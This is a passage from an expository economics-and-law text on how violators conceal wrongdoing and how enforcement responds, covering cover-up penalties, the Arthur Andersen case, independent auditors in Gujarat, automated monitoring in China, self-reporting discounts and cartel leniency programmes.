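Repeated inspections increase the share of violators that are secretive. Suppose every firm that is caught complies from then on, and nobody else changes. After three rounds of inspection, the 120 open violators have fallen to 15, but about 131 of the 180 secretive ones remain. Enforcement has halved the number of violators, but secretive firms, which inspectors seldom catch, have gone from 60 to 90 per cent of the total.

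The same bias affects what researchers learn from prisoners, convicted companies or lists of fines. The offenders who were caught may have been unusually careless, unlucky or easy to watch. They may also respond more to sanctions than those who escaped, since in the model a heavier fine deters unskilled hiders most. Researchers who studied only caught offenders could then overestimate how well heavier fines would work on everyone else.

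A researcher who knew the two detection rates could correct the figures. Dividing 18 by 0.1 gives 180 secretive violators, and dividing 60 by 0.5 gives 120 open ones. Enforcers seldom know these rates. Random audits like the Danish ones help them make better estimates, although auditors still miss some well-hidden violations.

### Firms that report themselves

A firm that looks for and reports its own violations is doing the opposite of concealing them. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. They must also commit to checking themselves regularly. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

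Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether disclosing a violation reliably predicted how a facility would behave later. They counted toxic chemical releases caused by abnormal events, such as leaking tanks and spills, at facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. An internal audit might prevent such releases by finding, for example, that the wall around a storage tank was too low to contain a spill. Facilities that disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves had fewer of these releases afterwards, on average.

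Toffel and Short found strong evidence of the improvement among facilities that already had clean records and none among facilities with a history of problems. Regulators seem to have made the same distinction, since they inspected the disclosing facilities with clean records less often but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others. In the version they published in 2011, Toffel and Short report that firms which disclosed and committed to self-policing improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, and they conclude that the lighter scrutiny of these firms was justified.

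Fewer inspections would by themselves reduce recorded violations, so the data on toxic releases are more useful evidence. But facilities report these releases themselves, and one that became more honest might report more spills even if it had fewer, which could hide some improvement at the facilities with poor records. Facilities also chose whether to disclose, so some managers may have come forward because they had already decided to clean up.

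Toffel and Short mention the argument that firms with poor records may disclose violations to improve their reputation with the regulator. Fear of being caught may also lead some firms to disclose violations rather than hide them, at least where the law rewards confession.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, were more skeptical of the Audit Policy. They compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and more often involved failures to report. A firm could disclose a minor violation while concealing a serious one. However, the policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm, which may explain some of the difference.

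EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that it made her less suspicious of a firm. Another thought a facility that had made one mistake was probably making others, and a former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". The results suggest that an inspector should consider a disclosure together with the facility's past record.

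### Compliance programmes kept for show

Many firms adopt codes of conduct, set up compliance offices or join voluntary schemes. In Toffel and Short's review of earlier research, most studies found little connection between such self-regulation and measurable improvements. Some firms did worse after adopting it, and some used it to hide wrongdoing.

Toffel and Short explain this with signalling theory, which economists developed to describe how sellers convince buyers of qualities that buyers cannot see. A signal separates good firms from bad ones only if the bad ones find it too costly to copy. Almost any firm can afford a code of conduct. The EPA described its WasteWise scheme as free and told firms they could decide how much time and money to invest, so a firm could join by filling in an online form and do nothing more.

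Disclosing a violation is a more costly signal, because the firm has to run regular audits and draws the regulator's attention to itself. In an invented example, the regulator's goodwill is worth $50,000 to a firm and the audits cost $30,000. If closer attention would cost a mostly compliant firm another $5,000 in fines and a serious violator $100,000, only the compliant firm gains by coming forward. But a violator that is confident it can keep its worst conduct hidden may still come forward, so even a costly signal can fail to distinguish the two.

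Firms' promises to police themselves seem more reliable when outsiders check on them. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes research by Short on hundreds of industrial facilities. Firms that had committed to policing themselves complied better under certain conditions, and watching them was more effective than warning them. If so, a regulator that stops inspecting a firm once the firm sets up a compliance programme may remove one of the reasons the programme works.

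### Heavier sanctions for violations that are harder to detect

A legislature could set higher fines for violators who are harder to catch. Bentham's rule, applied to each violator separately, sets the fine at the harm divided by that violator's detection probability. In the example of secretive and open firms, the fine for a violation that does $1,000 of harm would be $2,000 for an open firm and $10,000 for a secretive one. Both would face an expected fine of $1,000. Under a uniform fine of $2,000, the secretive firm's expected fine would be $200.

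Such a scale would also remove the reason to hide. If a violator spends e dollars on concealment and the fine is always the harm, h, divided by p(e), violating costs him

e + p(e) · h / p(e) = e + h

Concealment no longer lowers a potential violator's expected fine, so he does best to spend nothing on it. He also does best to comply unless his gain from the violation would exceed the harm it causes.

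However, a court would have to know p(e) for each violator it caught. It would need to estimate how likely he had been to escape, which depends on how much he had hidden, and he would have every reason to conceal that too. He might also be unable to pay the larger fine. A mistaken conviction would do five times as much damage to a secretive but compliant firm as to an open one.

American tax law uses a simpler measure. In *Six Degrees of Graduation*, Raskolnikov (2016) lists the likelihood of detection as one of six dimensions along which penalties can vary, and gives several examples. When a court rejects a transaction because its only real purpose was to save tax, the penalty is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction on his return and 40 per cent if he did not. A taxpayer who takes a doubtful position with a reasonable legal basis, generally understood by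 lawyers as about a one-in-four chance of being right, pays no penalty if he disclosed it. Efforts to conceal an underpayment also make a fraud penalty more likely.

These rules do not require anyone to estimate a probability, because the tax office can see from the return whether the taxpayer disclosed the transaction. But the difference between the penalties may be too small to encourage disclosure. Suppose a taxpayer owes $100,000, and the tax office has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the underpayment if he discloses the transaction and a 20 per cent chance if he does not. If caught, he pays the tax plus a penalty of 20 per cent if he disclosed or 40 per cent if he did not. Disclosing would then cost him $96,000 on average, and not disclosing $28,000. The doubled penalty makes disclosure cheaper only if his chance of being caught without it is above about 69 per cent.

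Raskolnikov notes that the dimensions can vary independently. One taxpayer may hide a somewhat aggressive position while another reports the same position openly, and the amounts may be large or small. A penalty for poor disclosure therefore should not replace a judgment about how serious the underlying violation was. He considers economists' work on the likelihood of detection more advanced than their work on some other dimensions, but still fairly far from how tax enforcement works.

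### Which precautions go with compliance

A precaution is better evidence of compliance if it would hurt a firm that was breaking the rule. For example, a factory that pays an independent laboratory to sample its outflow every week is protected against false accusations if it treats its waste, but creates evidence against itself if it doesn't. Complete logbooks and preserved e-mails have the same effect, provided the firm cannot alter them.

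Shredding documents, holding unrecorded meetings and stripping information from payment messages all make a firm harder to judge, whether or not it has broken the rules. These practices are more useful to violators, so they justify a closer look, although the firm may have an innocent reason for them. Withdrawing from a risky business, by contrast, removes the opportunity for a violation. An inspector still has to check that the firm has left the business and has not continued it through a subsidiary.

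Audits are good evidence only when the firm corrects the violations they find. A manager who commissions an audit and doesn't act on it has still learned which violations to hide. The absence of audits is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Pfaff and Sanchirico note, firms may avoid auditing themselves for fear that regulators will use the results against them. As a result, even a firm that wants to comply may know too little about its own violations.

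## Punishing cover-ups and making them harder

Secrecy may be weak evidence of a violation, but lawmakers can also act against it directly. They can make it a separate offence to shred a logbook, or they can organise inspections and records so that a factory gains little by shredding one. After the accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and other firms, the US Congress took the first approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which broadened the definition of obstruction of justice. The federal Sentencing Commission then raised the recommended prison terms. Sanchirico argues that such penalties are an unusually poor way to discourage concealment.

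### Covering up the cover-up

A penalty for shredding documents discourages shredding, but it also gives anyone who still shreds a reason to delete the e-mail that ordered it, just as a heavier fine gives polluters more reason to hide a discharge. If the state punishes the deletion too, they have a reason to hide that as well, and the same is true of every further penalty.

Court records contain examples of the first few steps. The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then lied about that testimony at her perjury trial. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, sued for allegedly assisting a fraud, failed to hand over e-mails as ordered. When the court asked for documents about that failure, the bank held some of those back too.

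Sanchirico uses an example to show why setting the same fine for every kind of concealment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a firm faces a $400,000 fine for shredding documents and another $400,000 fine for lying about it. After shredding, the firm can spend $1,000 preparing a false story that cuts its chance of paying the first fine by two percentage points and raises its chance of paying the second by one. On average, the story saves $8,000 and costs $5,000, including the preparation. If the legislature raises both fines to $1 million, the story saves $20,000 and costs $11,000, so the heavier fines make lying more attractive by raising its net value from $3,000 to $9,000. The example assumes that the story lowers one risk by more than it raises the other, but with equal fines no firm would pay for a story that didn't.

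At these odds, the fine for lying must be about twice the fine for shredding to make lying not worthwhile. But the heavier fine makes it worthwhile to hide the lie. If the odds are the same at every step, a $1 million fine for shredding requires fines of about $2 million for lying about it, $4 million for covering up the lie and $8 million for covering up that. A court could hardly apply such a scale, because it would have to tell these acts apart, and every defendant would claim to have committed the least serious one.

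American sentencing punished a second cover-up less than the first. Under the federal guidelines in force when Sanchirico wrote, someone with no criminal record could expect about 18 months in prison for obstructing justice. Obstructing the investigation of that obstruction added about six months, and he found no reported case in which a court had added anything for a further cover-up. Lying about the first lie therefore reduced a defendant's expected time in prison unless it raised his risk of the extra six months by more than three times as much as it lowered his risk of the 18. The reform after Enron widened the gap by adding five months to the first penalty and only one to the second. In Lil' Kim's case, the prosecutor asked for two years and nine months, citing her lies at the trial, but the judge gave her a year and a day.

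### Arthur Andersen's documents

The case against Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, tested how far the law could punish the destruction of documents. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), one of the firm's lawyers wrote in notes on 9 October 2001 that an investigation by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was "highly probable". The next day, a partner urged staff at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy. He said that if they destroyed something under the policy and a lawsuit was filed the day after, "that's great".

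On 19 October Enron forwarded Andersen a letter from the SEC about its investigation. Over the next few days, managers repeatedly told the Enron team to follow Andersen's document retention policy, and staff destroyed large amounts of paper and e-mail. David Duncan, who led the team, began to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of an investigator from his own firm. On 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena, Duncan's secretary told staff to stop shredding.

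The managers cited only the policy in their instructions, which gave the shredding an innocent explanation. This may have helped conceal the cover-up as well as the contents of the documents, whether or not anyone intended it. But the policy required staff to keep anything related to threatened litigation.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from official proceedings. The jurors had declared themselves deadlocked after seven days and took three more to agree. In May 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and that an intention to "impede" official fact-finding was enough. The justices thought the word "impede" covered innocent people, such as a mother who advises her son to use his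 right to silence. They also held that, to be guilty, the firm must have had a particular proceeding in mind. Their ruling that the jury had applied the wrong test left open whether Andersen was innocent.

The justices also accepted that businesses commonly adopt document policies partly to keep information from the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow them. A firm can therefore lower its legal risk by shredding documents on a schedule, before any investigation is in sight. The chip maker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day". Andersen had fallen behind with its routine shredding after dismissing some of the staff who did it. If it had kept them, it might have had much less to destroy in October, and prosecutors might have had no case.

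### Where the regress stops

Sanchirico's argument allows for cover-ups to stop at some point, since violators have reason to hide a cover-up only if the state can detect and punish it. American courts seldom went beyond the second cover-up, so the practical question is whether penalizing shredding leads violators to put much effort into hiding the shredding.

Punishing cover-ups may not lead to more concealment, because people who are deterred from shredding have no shredding to hide. Sanchirico accepts that this effect could outweigh the added incentive to hide a cover-up. Hiding it may also cost too much. In his example, where both fines are $1 million, the false story is worth preparing if it costs $1,000, but not if it costs more than $10,000. Someone who bribes a witness and pays through a cousin to hide the bribe has two people who could talk. If hiding the bribe costs more than it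 saves, he won't do it, and the penalty for bribery works like any other penalty.

Sometimes one piece of evidence exposes both the violation and the concealment. An inspector who digs up a buried pipe has found both, so the factory has no separate cover-up to hide. However, the penalty for concealment then adds to the fine for the discharge. In the worked example, suppose a violator pays $100 if caught, plus another $100 if he tried to hide. Someone who hides now faces a $200 fine, so violations fall from 73.9 to 67.0 per cent, as they do when the fine doubles, but those who still violate hide more. A violator would give up hiding only if the extra penalty exceeded about $990, because below that, hiding costs him less than the $50 he would expect to pay for violating openly.

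One reason to keep such penalties is that the threat of prison for obstruction deters the original fraud by making it riskier to cover up. Sanchirico would keep the penalties for perjury and obstruction but rely on them less than the law relies on penalties for theft. His argument for the regress rests on theory and court cases, and he does not measure whether longer sentences for obstruction led defendants to hide their obstruction better.

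Tabbach and Nussim are more pessimistic. They find that punishing concealment after the event may increase both avoidance and crime, because it raises the benefits of avoidance as well as its costs, and because more avoidance generally leads to more crime and vice versa. Where feasible, regulating avoidance in advance, for instance through a tax, reduces both. A tax on radar detectors would work this way, since drivers would pay it when they bought one, whether or not the police ever stopped them.

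Regulating cover-ups in advance requires something the state can observe. A tax on buried pipes would fail, for example, because nobody would declare one. Tabbach and Nussim suggest making lawyers and accountants liable for their clients' avoidance efforts. An accountant who might have to pay for a client's cover-up will refuse to help or charge more, so concealment becomes harder or more expensive before the client has hidden anything. But the accountant then has a reason to hide his own part in it.

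### Missing records

Courts can also penalise concealment by making the case harder for the offending party to win. A judge may tell jurors that they can assume a missing document would have hurt the party that failed to produce it, an assumption lawyers call an adverse inference. In Morgan Stanley's case, the judge first shifted the burden of proof, requiring the bank to show that it had not assisted the fraud. When the obstruction continued, the judge ruled that the jury should essentially treat the bank's assistance as established.

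Sanchirico points out that such measures only raise the chance of a penalty that the party was already trying to escape. Suppose a firm faces damages of $1 million. It has a 60 per cent chance of losing if it produces a memo, and a 20 per cent chance if it destroys the memo unnoticed. Even if a firm caught destroying evidence always loses, the firm gains by destroying the memo if the court has less than a 50 per cent chance of finding out. If that chance is 25 per cent, the firm cuts its expected loss from $600,000 to $400,000.

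A duty to keep records can make an adverse inference more effective, because it makes destroyed evidence easier to notice. If the law requires a factory to log its discharges every day, an inspector can see that a page is missing without knowing what was on it. In the example, a firm that is certain to be caught destroying the memo would do better to produce it. The law can also punish a firm for the missing page, which avoids having to prove intent, the problem that undid the Andersen conviction.

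The factory may respond by writing false entries, so record-keeping duties work best when someone else holds a matching record, as employers did for Danish wages. These duties can also be harsh on an honest firm that loses a page.

### Making concealment less effective

Sanchirico would put more effort into reducing what violators gain from each dollar or hour they spend on concealment. With a $1 million fine, spending $100,000 on concealment makes sense only if it lowers the probability of detection by at least ten percentage points. If investigators change their methods so that the same spending lowers it by only five points, a violator is better off keeping the money. This approach involves no penalty for concealment, so it gives violators no new reason to hide what they have done.

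Courts already make cover-ups harder when they question witnesses. A witness with an invented story has to answer mostly from memory, without seeing the questions beforehand, while the questioner can use notes and software to check each answer against earlier ones. Even after hours of coaching, a tired witness may slip at the end of the day. Prosecutors can also offer one conspirator leniency in exchange for evidence against the others. An employee who knows this may keep a copy of the file his manager told him to shred.

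These methods cost public money and give investigators powers they may abuse, but prosecuting obstruction is expensive too. To see what the state might gain, suppose that in the worked example it leaves the fine at $100 but makes each dollar of concealment half as effective, so that the 0.1 in the formula for the detection probability becomes 0.05.

| Policy | Spent on concealment per violator | Detection probability | People who violate | Detected violators per 100 people |
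|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 fine | $16.1 | 10% | 73.9% | 7.4 |
| $200 fine | $23.0 | 5% | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| $100 fine, concealment half as effective | $18.3 | 20% | 61.7% | 12.3 |

Making concealment less effective prevents nearly twice as many violations as doubling the fine. But the agency's records could make it look like a failure, because detected cases rise by two-thirds even though violations fall by a sixth. A minister who judged the two policies by the number of detected cases would probably choose to double the fine.

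Each remaining violator spends a little more on concealment than before. Sanchirico warns that merely making concealment harder can lead people to try harder. To reduce each violator's spending, the state has to make the last dollar spent on concealment achieve less than it did. In this example it achieves slightly more, because the violator is now further from being safe. Total spending still falls, from $1,190 to $1,130 per 100 people, but only because there are fewer violators. If concealment became only a fifth as effective as it was originally, nobody would find it worth paying for. Half the population would then violate the rule, and the authorities would catch half of them.

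A tax that doubled the price of concealment would have the same effect on violations as making concealment half as effective. Violators would again spend $18.3 each, but half of that would go to the state instead of being wasted.

### Independent auditors in Gujarat

A factory that chooses and pays its own auditor may find it easy to hide violations. Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required many highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported the plants' pollution readings to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could lose the client. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably made up their readings.

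In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of this system in a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the sampling. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these checks also earned more. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

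Among plants that chose their own auditors, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that the plant met the standard, and many of these were just below the limit. The reform made such false readings 80 per cent less common. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the results held when the researchers compared each auditor's readings under the two systems. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the new incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

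Plants under the reform also polluted less than the other plants. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The reform did not increase any penalty for polluting. The regulator could already close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but it had little reliable evidence to act on. In the same researchers' concurrent experiment, doubling the number of inspections left average emissions unchanged. Better information seems to have achieved more than extra inspections.

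Auditors reported more pollution at the reformed plants even though those plants were becoming cleaner, so an official who saw only the audit reports might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of its parts. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and one who is checked but needs the plant to rehire him still benefits from being known as lenient.

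### Automatic monitors in China

In China, local authorities reported their own cities' air quality and could alter the figures with little oversight. Between about 2013 and 2015, the country built a national network of roughly 1,500 automated stations. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, when monitoring became automatic. Cities made the switch on different days, so the researchers could make 654 comparisons of readings just before and after a switch.

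Reported pollution rose by 35 per cent as soon as monitoring became automatic, and it stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier on exactly those days, so the earlier figures were probably too low. If the automatic readings were accurate, the earlier ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues add that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

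People searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had led them to protect themselves too little. The jump in readings shows that reporting became more honest, but it does not show whether factories then polluted less.

Automatic monitors still depend on the people who buy and run them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a study of pollution control in China, links under-reporting after a reform to collusive ties formed through procurement. If a state stops polluters from choosing their own monitors, it still has to check whoever chooses them instead.

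## Lower penalties for those who report themselves

Independent auditors and automatic monitors make violations harder to hide, but someone has to pay for them. The violator already knows what happened, and the law can give him a reason to disclose it through a self-reporting discount, a lower sanction for those who report a violation before the authorities detect it. American sentencing guidelines, for example, recommend harsher treatment for organisations that keep quiet about their offences than for those that report them. However, a lower penalty for those who confess may also do less to deter violations.

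### What silence costs

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a discount can leave deterrence unchanged. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone who has committed a harmful act. Someone who confesses before the examination pays r instead. A risk-neutral violator confesses if

r ≤ p · s

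A person deciding whether to commit the act considers the smaller of these two expected penalties. If the authority sets r equal to ps, the expected penalty is the same as before, so the same people commit the act.

Suppose nobody can hide a violation when examined, the fine is $100, and the authority examines half the population. A violator who stays silent pays $50 on average, so a $50 fine for those who report themselves is just low enough to make him confess. If the gains from violating are spread evenly between $0 and $100, half the population violates with or without the lower fine.

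The authority saves money because it no longer needs to examine people who have confessed. In a group of 100 people, 50 of them violators, it used to make 50 visits, which gave each person a one-in-two chance of being examined. Once the violators report themselves, it needs only 25 visits to keep that chance the same for the remaining 50.

All 25 visits are to people who obeyed the rule. A ministry that judged inspectors by the violations they found might dismiss them as useless, and the confessions would then stop, because violators would risk nothing by staying silent. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, some inspection is always worthwhile when violators can report themselves, even where it would otherwise cost more than it achieved.

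People who dislike risk benefit further from confessing because they exchange an uncertain sanction for a certain one. Kaplow and Shavell add that self-reporting reduces the need for prison.

### Concealment that nobody has to buy

Kaplow and Shavell's violators cannot affect the probability of detection. If they can, staying silent also costs them whatever they spend on hiding, and the condition for reporting becomes

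r ≤ e + p(e) · f

In the worked example with a $100 fine, a violator who stays silent spends $16.1 on concealment and pays $10 in expected fines, a total of $26.1. If the fine for self-reporting is $26, every violator confesses, and the share of people who violate rises only from 73.9 to 74 per cent. The state collects $1,924 per 100 people instead of $739. Violators' total expense barely changes, because the extra revenue is money they would have spent on concealment.

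Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, identified this saving and also found that self-reporting can sometimes let the government deter offences with less enforcement effort, because people who report no longer try to avoid detection.

The authority must set the fine for self-reporting without knowing how much violators spend on concealment. It knows from its records that violators pay an average of $10 each, but if it charged $10 for a confession, 90 per cent of people would violate. If it ignored concealment and charged $50, nobody would report. Charging too much does less harm than charging too little, because it leaves deterrence unchanged. An authority unsure of the right fine could therefore start high and lower it until violators begin to report themselves.

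Self-reporting also changes how large the fine should be for violators who don't report themselves. Malik argued against very heavy fines on the grounds that violators waste money trying to escape them. The next table again assumes that each violation does $60 of harm and leaves out the cost of inspectors.

| Fine for silent violators | Reporting fine | People who violate | Net result per 100 people without reporting | Net result with reporting |
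|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 90% | −$450 | −$450 |
| $100 | $26 | 74% | −$960 | $220 |
| $200 | $33 | 67% | −$1,110 | $440 |

When violators can report themselves for a lower penalty, the best of the three fines is $200 instead of $20. People still fear the heavy fine, but they respond by confessing and spend nothing on concealment. This result depends on every violator finding the lower penalty attractive.

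### Violators who face different risks

*Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) found that when some violators are harder to catch than others, the best policy does not lead all of them to report. Getting those with a high enough risk of being caught to report can still help.

The earlier example of skilled and unskilled hiders shows why. Under a $100 fine, staying silent costs an unskilled hider $38.3 but a skilled one only $16.5.

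| Reporting fine | Who reports | Skilled hiders who violate | Unskilled hiders who violate | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | Nobody | 83.5% | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| $38 | Unskilled violators | 83.5% | 62.0% | 72.7% |
| $26 | Unskilled violators | 83.5% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| $16 | All violators | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |

A reporting fine of $26 works well when everyone is equally good at hiding violations, but it does harm when skill varies. It is still too high for skilled violators to report themselves, and it makes violations cheaper for unskilled ones. At $38, the authority keeps nearly all its deterrence and ends unskilled violators' spending on concealment, but it learns nothing about the people who were hardest to catch.

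After the act, violators may also learn more about their risk of being caught. For instance, a factory manager may discover the next morning that a passer-by filmed the discharge. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, point out that the discount then works as an option, which the violator can use if detection looks likely and ignore otherwise.

Suppose the fine for a discharge is $100 and the chance that somebody saw it is 50 per cent. The manager's risk of detection is 80 per cent if there was a witness and 20 per cent if there was not. Without a discount, the discharge costs him $50 on average. If he can report for $50 once he knows whether there was a witness, he reports only when there was one. Otherwise he stays silent, at an expected cost of $20. The discount therefore lowers his average cost of polluting to $35. To keep that average at $50, the authority would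 have to charge $80 for a report. Feess and Walzl find that when violators' risks of detection are uniformly distributed, the best discount gets smaller as those risks differ more. With other distributions, greater differences in risk can have opposing effects on the best discount.

### Firms that prefer not to look

The cases so far have involved violators who knew about their own violations, but a company often doesn't know about its own. A salesman may bribe an official, or a driver may dump chemicals, without telling head office. Under American law the company is generally liable even if it had forbidden the act. One purpose of this rule is to make companies watch their employees.

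Holding a firm liable for its employees' fraud can discourage it from monitoring them. Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) gives the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' calls to check for fraud. The recordings deter some brokers, but they also preserve evidence of the frauds that still happen, and prosecutors can demand them. If the added liability outweighs the liability avoided through deterrence, the firm does better not to record. Arlen and Kraakman call this a "perverse effect", a term from Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994).

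Suppose a firm's brokers commit 100 frauds if their calls aren't recorded and 60 if they are. Without recordings, the government learns of one fraud in ten. With recordings, it learns of one in four if the firm keeps quiet and one in two if the firm reports what it finds.

| What the firm does | Frauds | Frauds the government learns of | Total with a $1 million fine for each | Total if the fine depends on the firm's conduct |
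|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no recordings | 100 | 10 | $10 million | $30 million |
| Records but does not report | 60 | 15 | $15 million | $45 million |
| Records and reports | 60 | 30 | $30 million | $24 million |

With a flat fine of $1 million for each fraud, the firm pays least if it makes no recordings, even if the equipment is free. Doubling the fine widens the gap between the first two rows from $5 million to $10 million, which makes recording even less attractive.

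The last column follows Arlen and Kraakman's remedy, called a composite regime. The law sets a high fine, here $3 million per fraud, and lowers it for firms that monitor their employees, investigate suspicions and report what they find. Firms that do all of this still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, which is $800,000 per fraud if each does $400,000 of harm and the government learns of half of them. The firm then does best to record and report, as long as the recording system costs less than $6 million.

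The remaining $800,000 gives the company a reason to prevent fraud in ways that no court could specify in advance, such as paying managers according to long-run rather than short-run profits. If the company owed nothing once it had a monitoring system, it could keep rewarding brokers for sales they could make only through fraud. It would also expand the business, because victims would bear part of the cost.

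The duty to investigate also makes the firm's own threats more believable. Once a fraud has happened, an investigation costs money and may bring a fine, so employees may expect the firm to ignore the fraud. They have less reason to expect this if the firm would lose its discount for ignoring it.

Arlen and Kraakman thought the American rules of the 1990s failed to give firms good reason to monitor and report violations. They criticised the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991, which reduced fines for firms with compliance programmes, and state privileges for environmental audits, which stopped others from using a firm's own findings against it. At least 18 states had some kind of audit privilege by the end of 1996.

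A compliance programme is easier to fake than a report of an actual fraud, so a discount for having one can also attract firms that want only the discount. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, warned that firms might spend just enough on compliance to shift liability away from themselves and then take less care. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues on similar grounds that countries should not exempt a company from liability solely because it has adopted an apparently effective programme.

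The US Justice Department now bases much of its leniency towards companies on whether they disclose their misconduct. Under a Criminal Division policy revised in May 2025, prosecutors decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as very serious harm. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct. If it reports in good faith but does not meet every condition, it can usually expect an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 75 per cent below the bottom of the recommended range. A company that cooperates but did not report itself can get a reduction of at most 50 per cent.

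Even an offer not to prosecute may not persuade a company to report itself if it thinks detection is unlikely. Suppose a firm made $40 million through bribery and the recommended fine starts at $100 million. Disclosure costs it the $40 million. If it stays silent and prosecutors find out, it loses the $40 million and, if it then cooperates fully, pays a $50 million fine. Leaving aside lawyers' fees and reputation, silence is cheaper if the firm puts its chance of detection below about 44 per cent.

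### Employees who come forward

Lower penalties for companies don't settle how the employee should be treated. In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) model an employee who gains from an act that harms both his employer and the public, such as ignoring a safety rule that takes up his time. The employer can write a contract that prevents the act, or tolerate it if prevention would cost too much. The employee can confess to the authority before any accident happens.

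Angelucci and Han find that the employer should receive a partial reduction in its own sanction after a confession. This gives employers who tolerate misconduct a reason to encourage confessions, which saves the authority some audits. A full reduction would remove the employer's reason to prevent the misconduct.

They also find that the employee should face a smaller sanction for confessing than the expected sanction for staying silent, and no sanction for confessing if he is risk neutral. This leniency makes the violation more tempting to him, but in their model it lets the authority increase deterrence without more audits, because the employer adjusts the contract. The result depends on employers knowing how much each employee stands to gain, which few real employers do.

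If the employer catches the employee and reports him, Angelucci and Han would reduce the employer's sanction but punish the employee in full. The employee then has two reasons to confess early, since both his employer and the authority may catch him. They note that American and European authorities, by contrast, often spare the employees involved as well as the company when it reports, and that schemes for employees who report on their own are rare.

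### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel needs at least two firms, and each of them can expose the others. Leniency programmes exploit this by sparing the first member to confess and punishing the rest. If p is the probability that the authority discovers the cartel by itself, d the probability that another member confesses first, and F the fine, a silent member expects to pay

[d + (1 − d) · p] · F

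A firm that faces a $100 million fine and a 15 per cent risk of discovery expects to pay $15 million if it trusts its partners. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them will confess, it expects to pay $40.5 million, even though the authority has hired no more investigators.

The US Justice Department adopted a stronger leniency policy in August 1993 and, according to Angelucci and Han, has called the programme "its most important investigative tool for detecting cartel activity". But the number of confessions cannot show whether cartels became rarer, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Most of the published estimates collected in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the share of cartels uncovered since the Second World War between 10 and 33 per cent.

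Researchers can get around this problem by looking at how the number of discoveries changes over time. Suppose there are 100 cartels. Each year the authority discovers 10, another 10 break up by themselves, and 20 new ones form. A leniency programme then doubles each cartel's chance of being discovered, so the authority finds 20 in the first year. If firms keep forming 20 cartels a year, the total shrinks and discoveries settle at about 13 a year, still above the original 10. If the programme also halves the number of new cartels, discoveries settle at about 7 a year. A rise in discoveries followed by a fall below the original level therefore suggests that the programme both exposes cartels and discourages new ones.

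Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, derived predictions of this kind from a model of cartel behaviour and tested them on every American cartel indictment and equivalent charge over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. This is better evidence than a count of confessions, but it relies on one change in one country, so anything else that altered cartels or enforcement around the same time could distort it. Brenner (2009) found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder. His data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission revised the programme.

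Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered cartels because the researcher sees every agreement. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) had pairs of participants compete on price and let them agree to fix prices. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because members punished partners who undercut them by reporting to the authority. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that survived were more stable. When the researchers also paid participants for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

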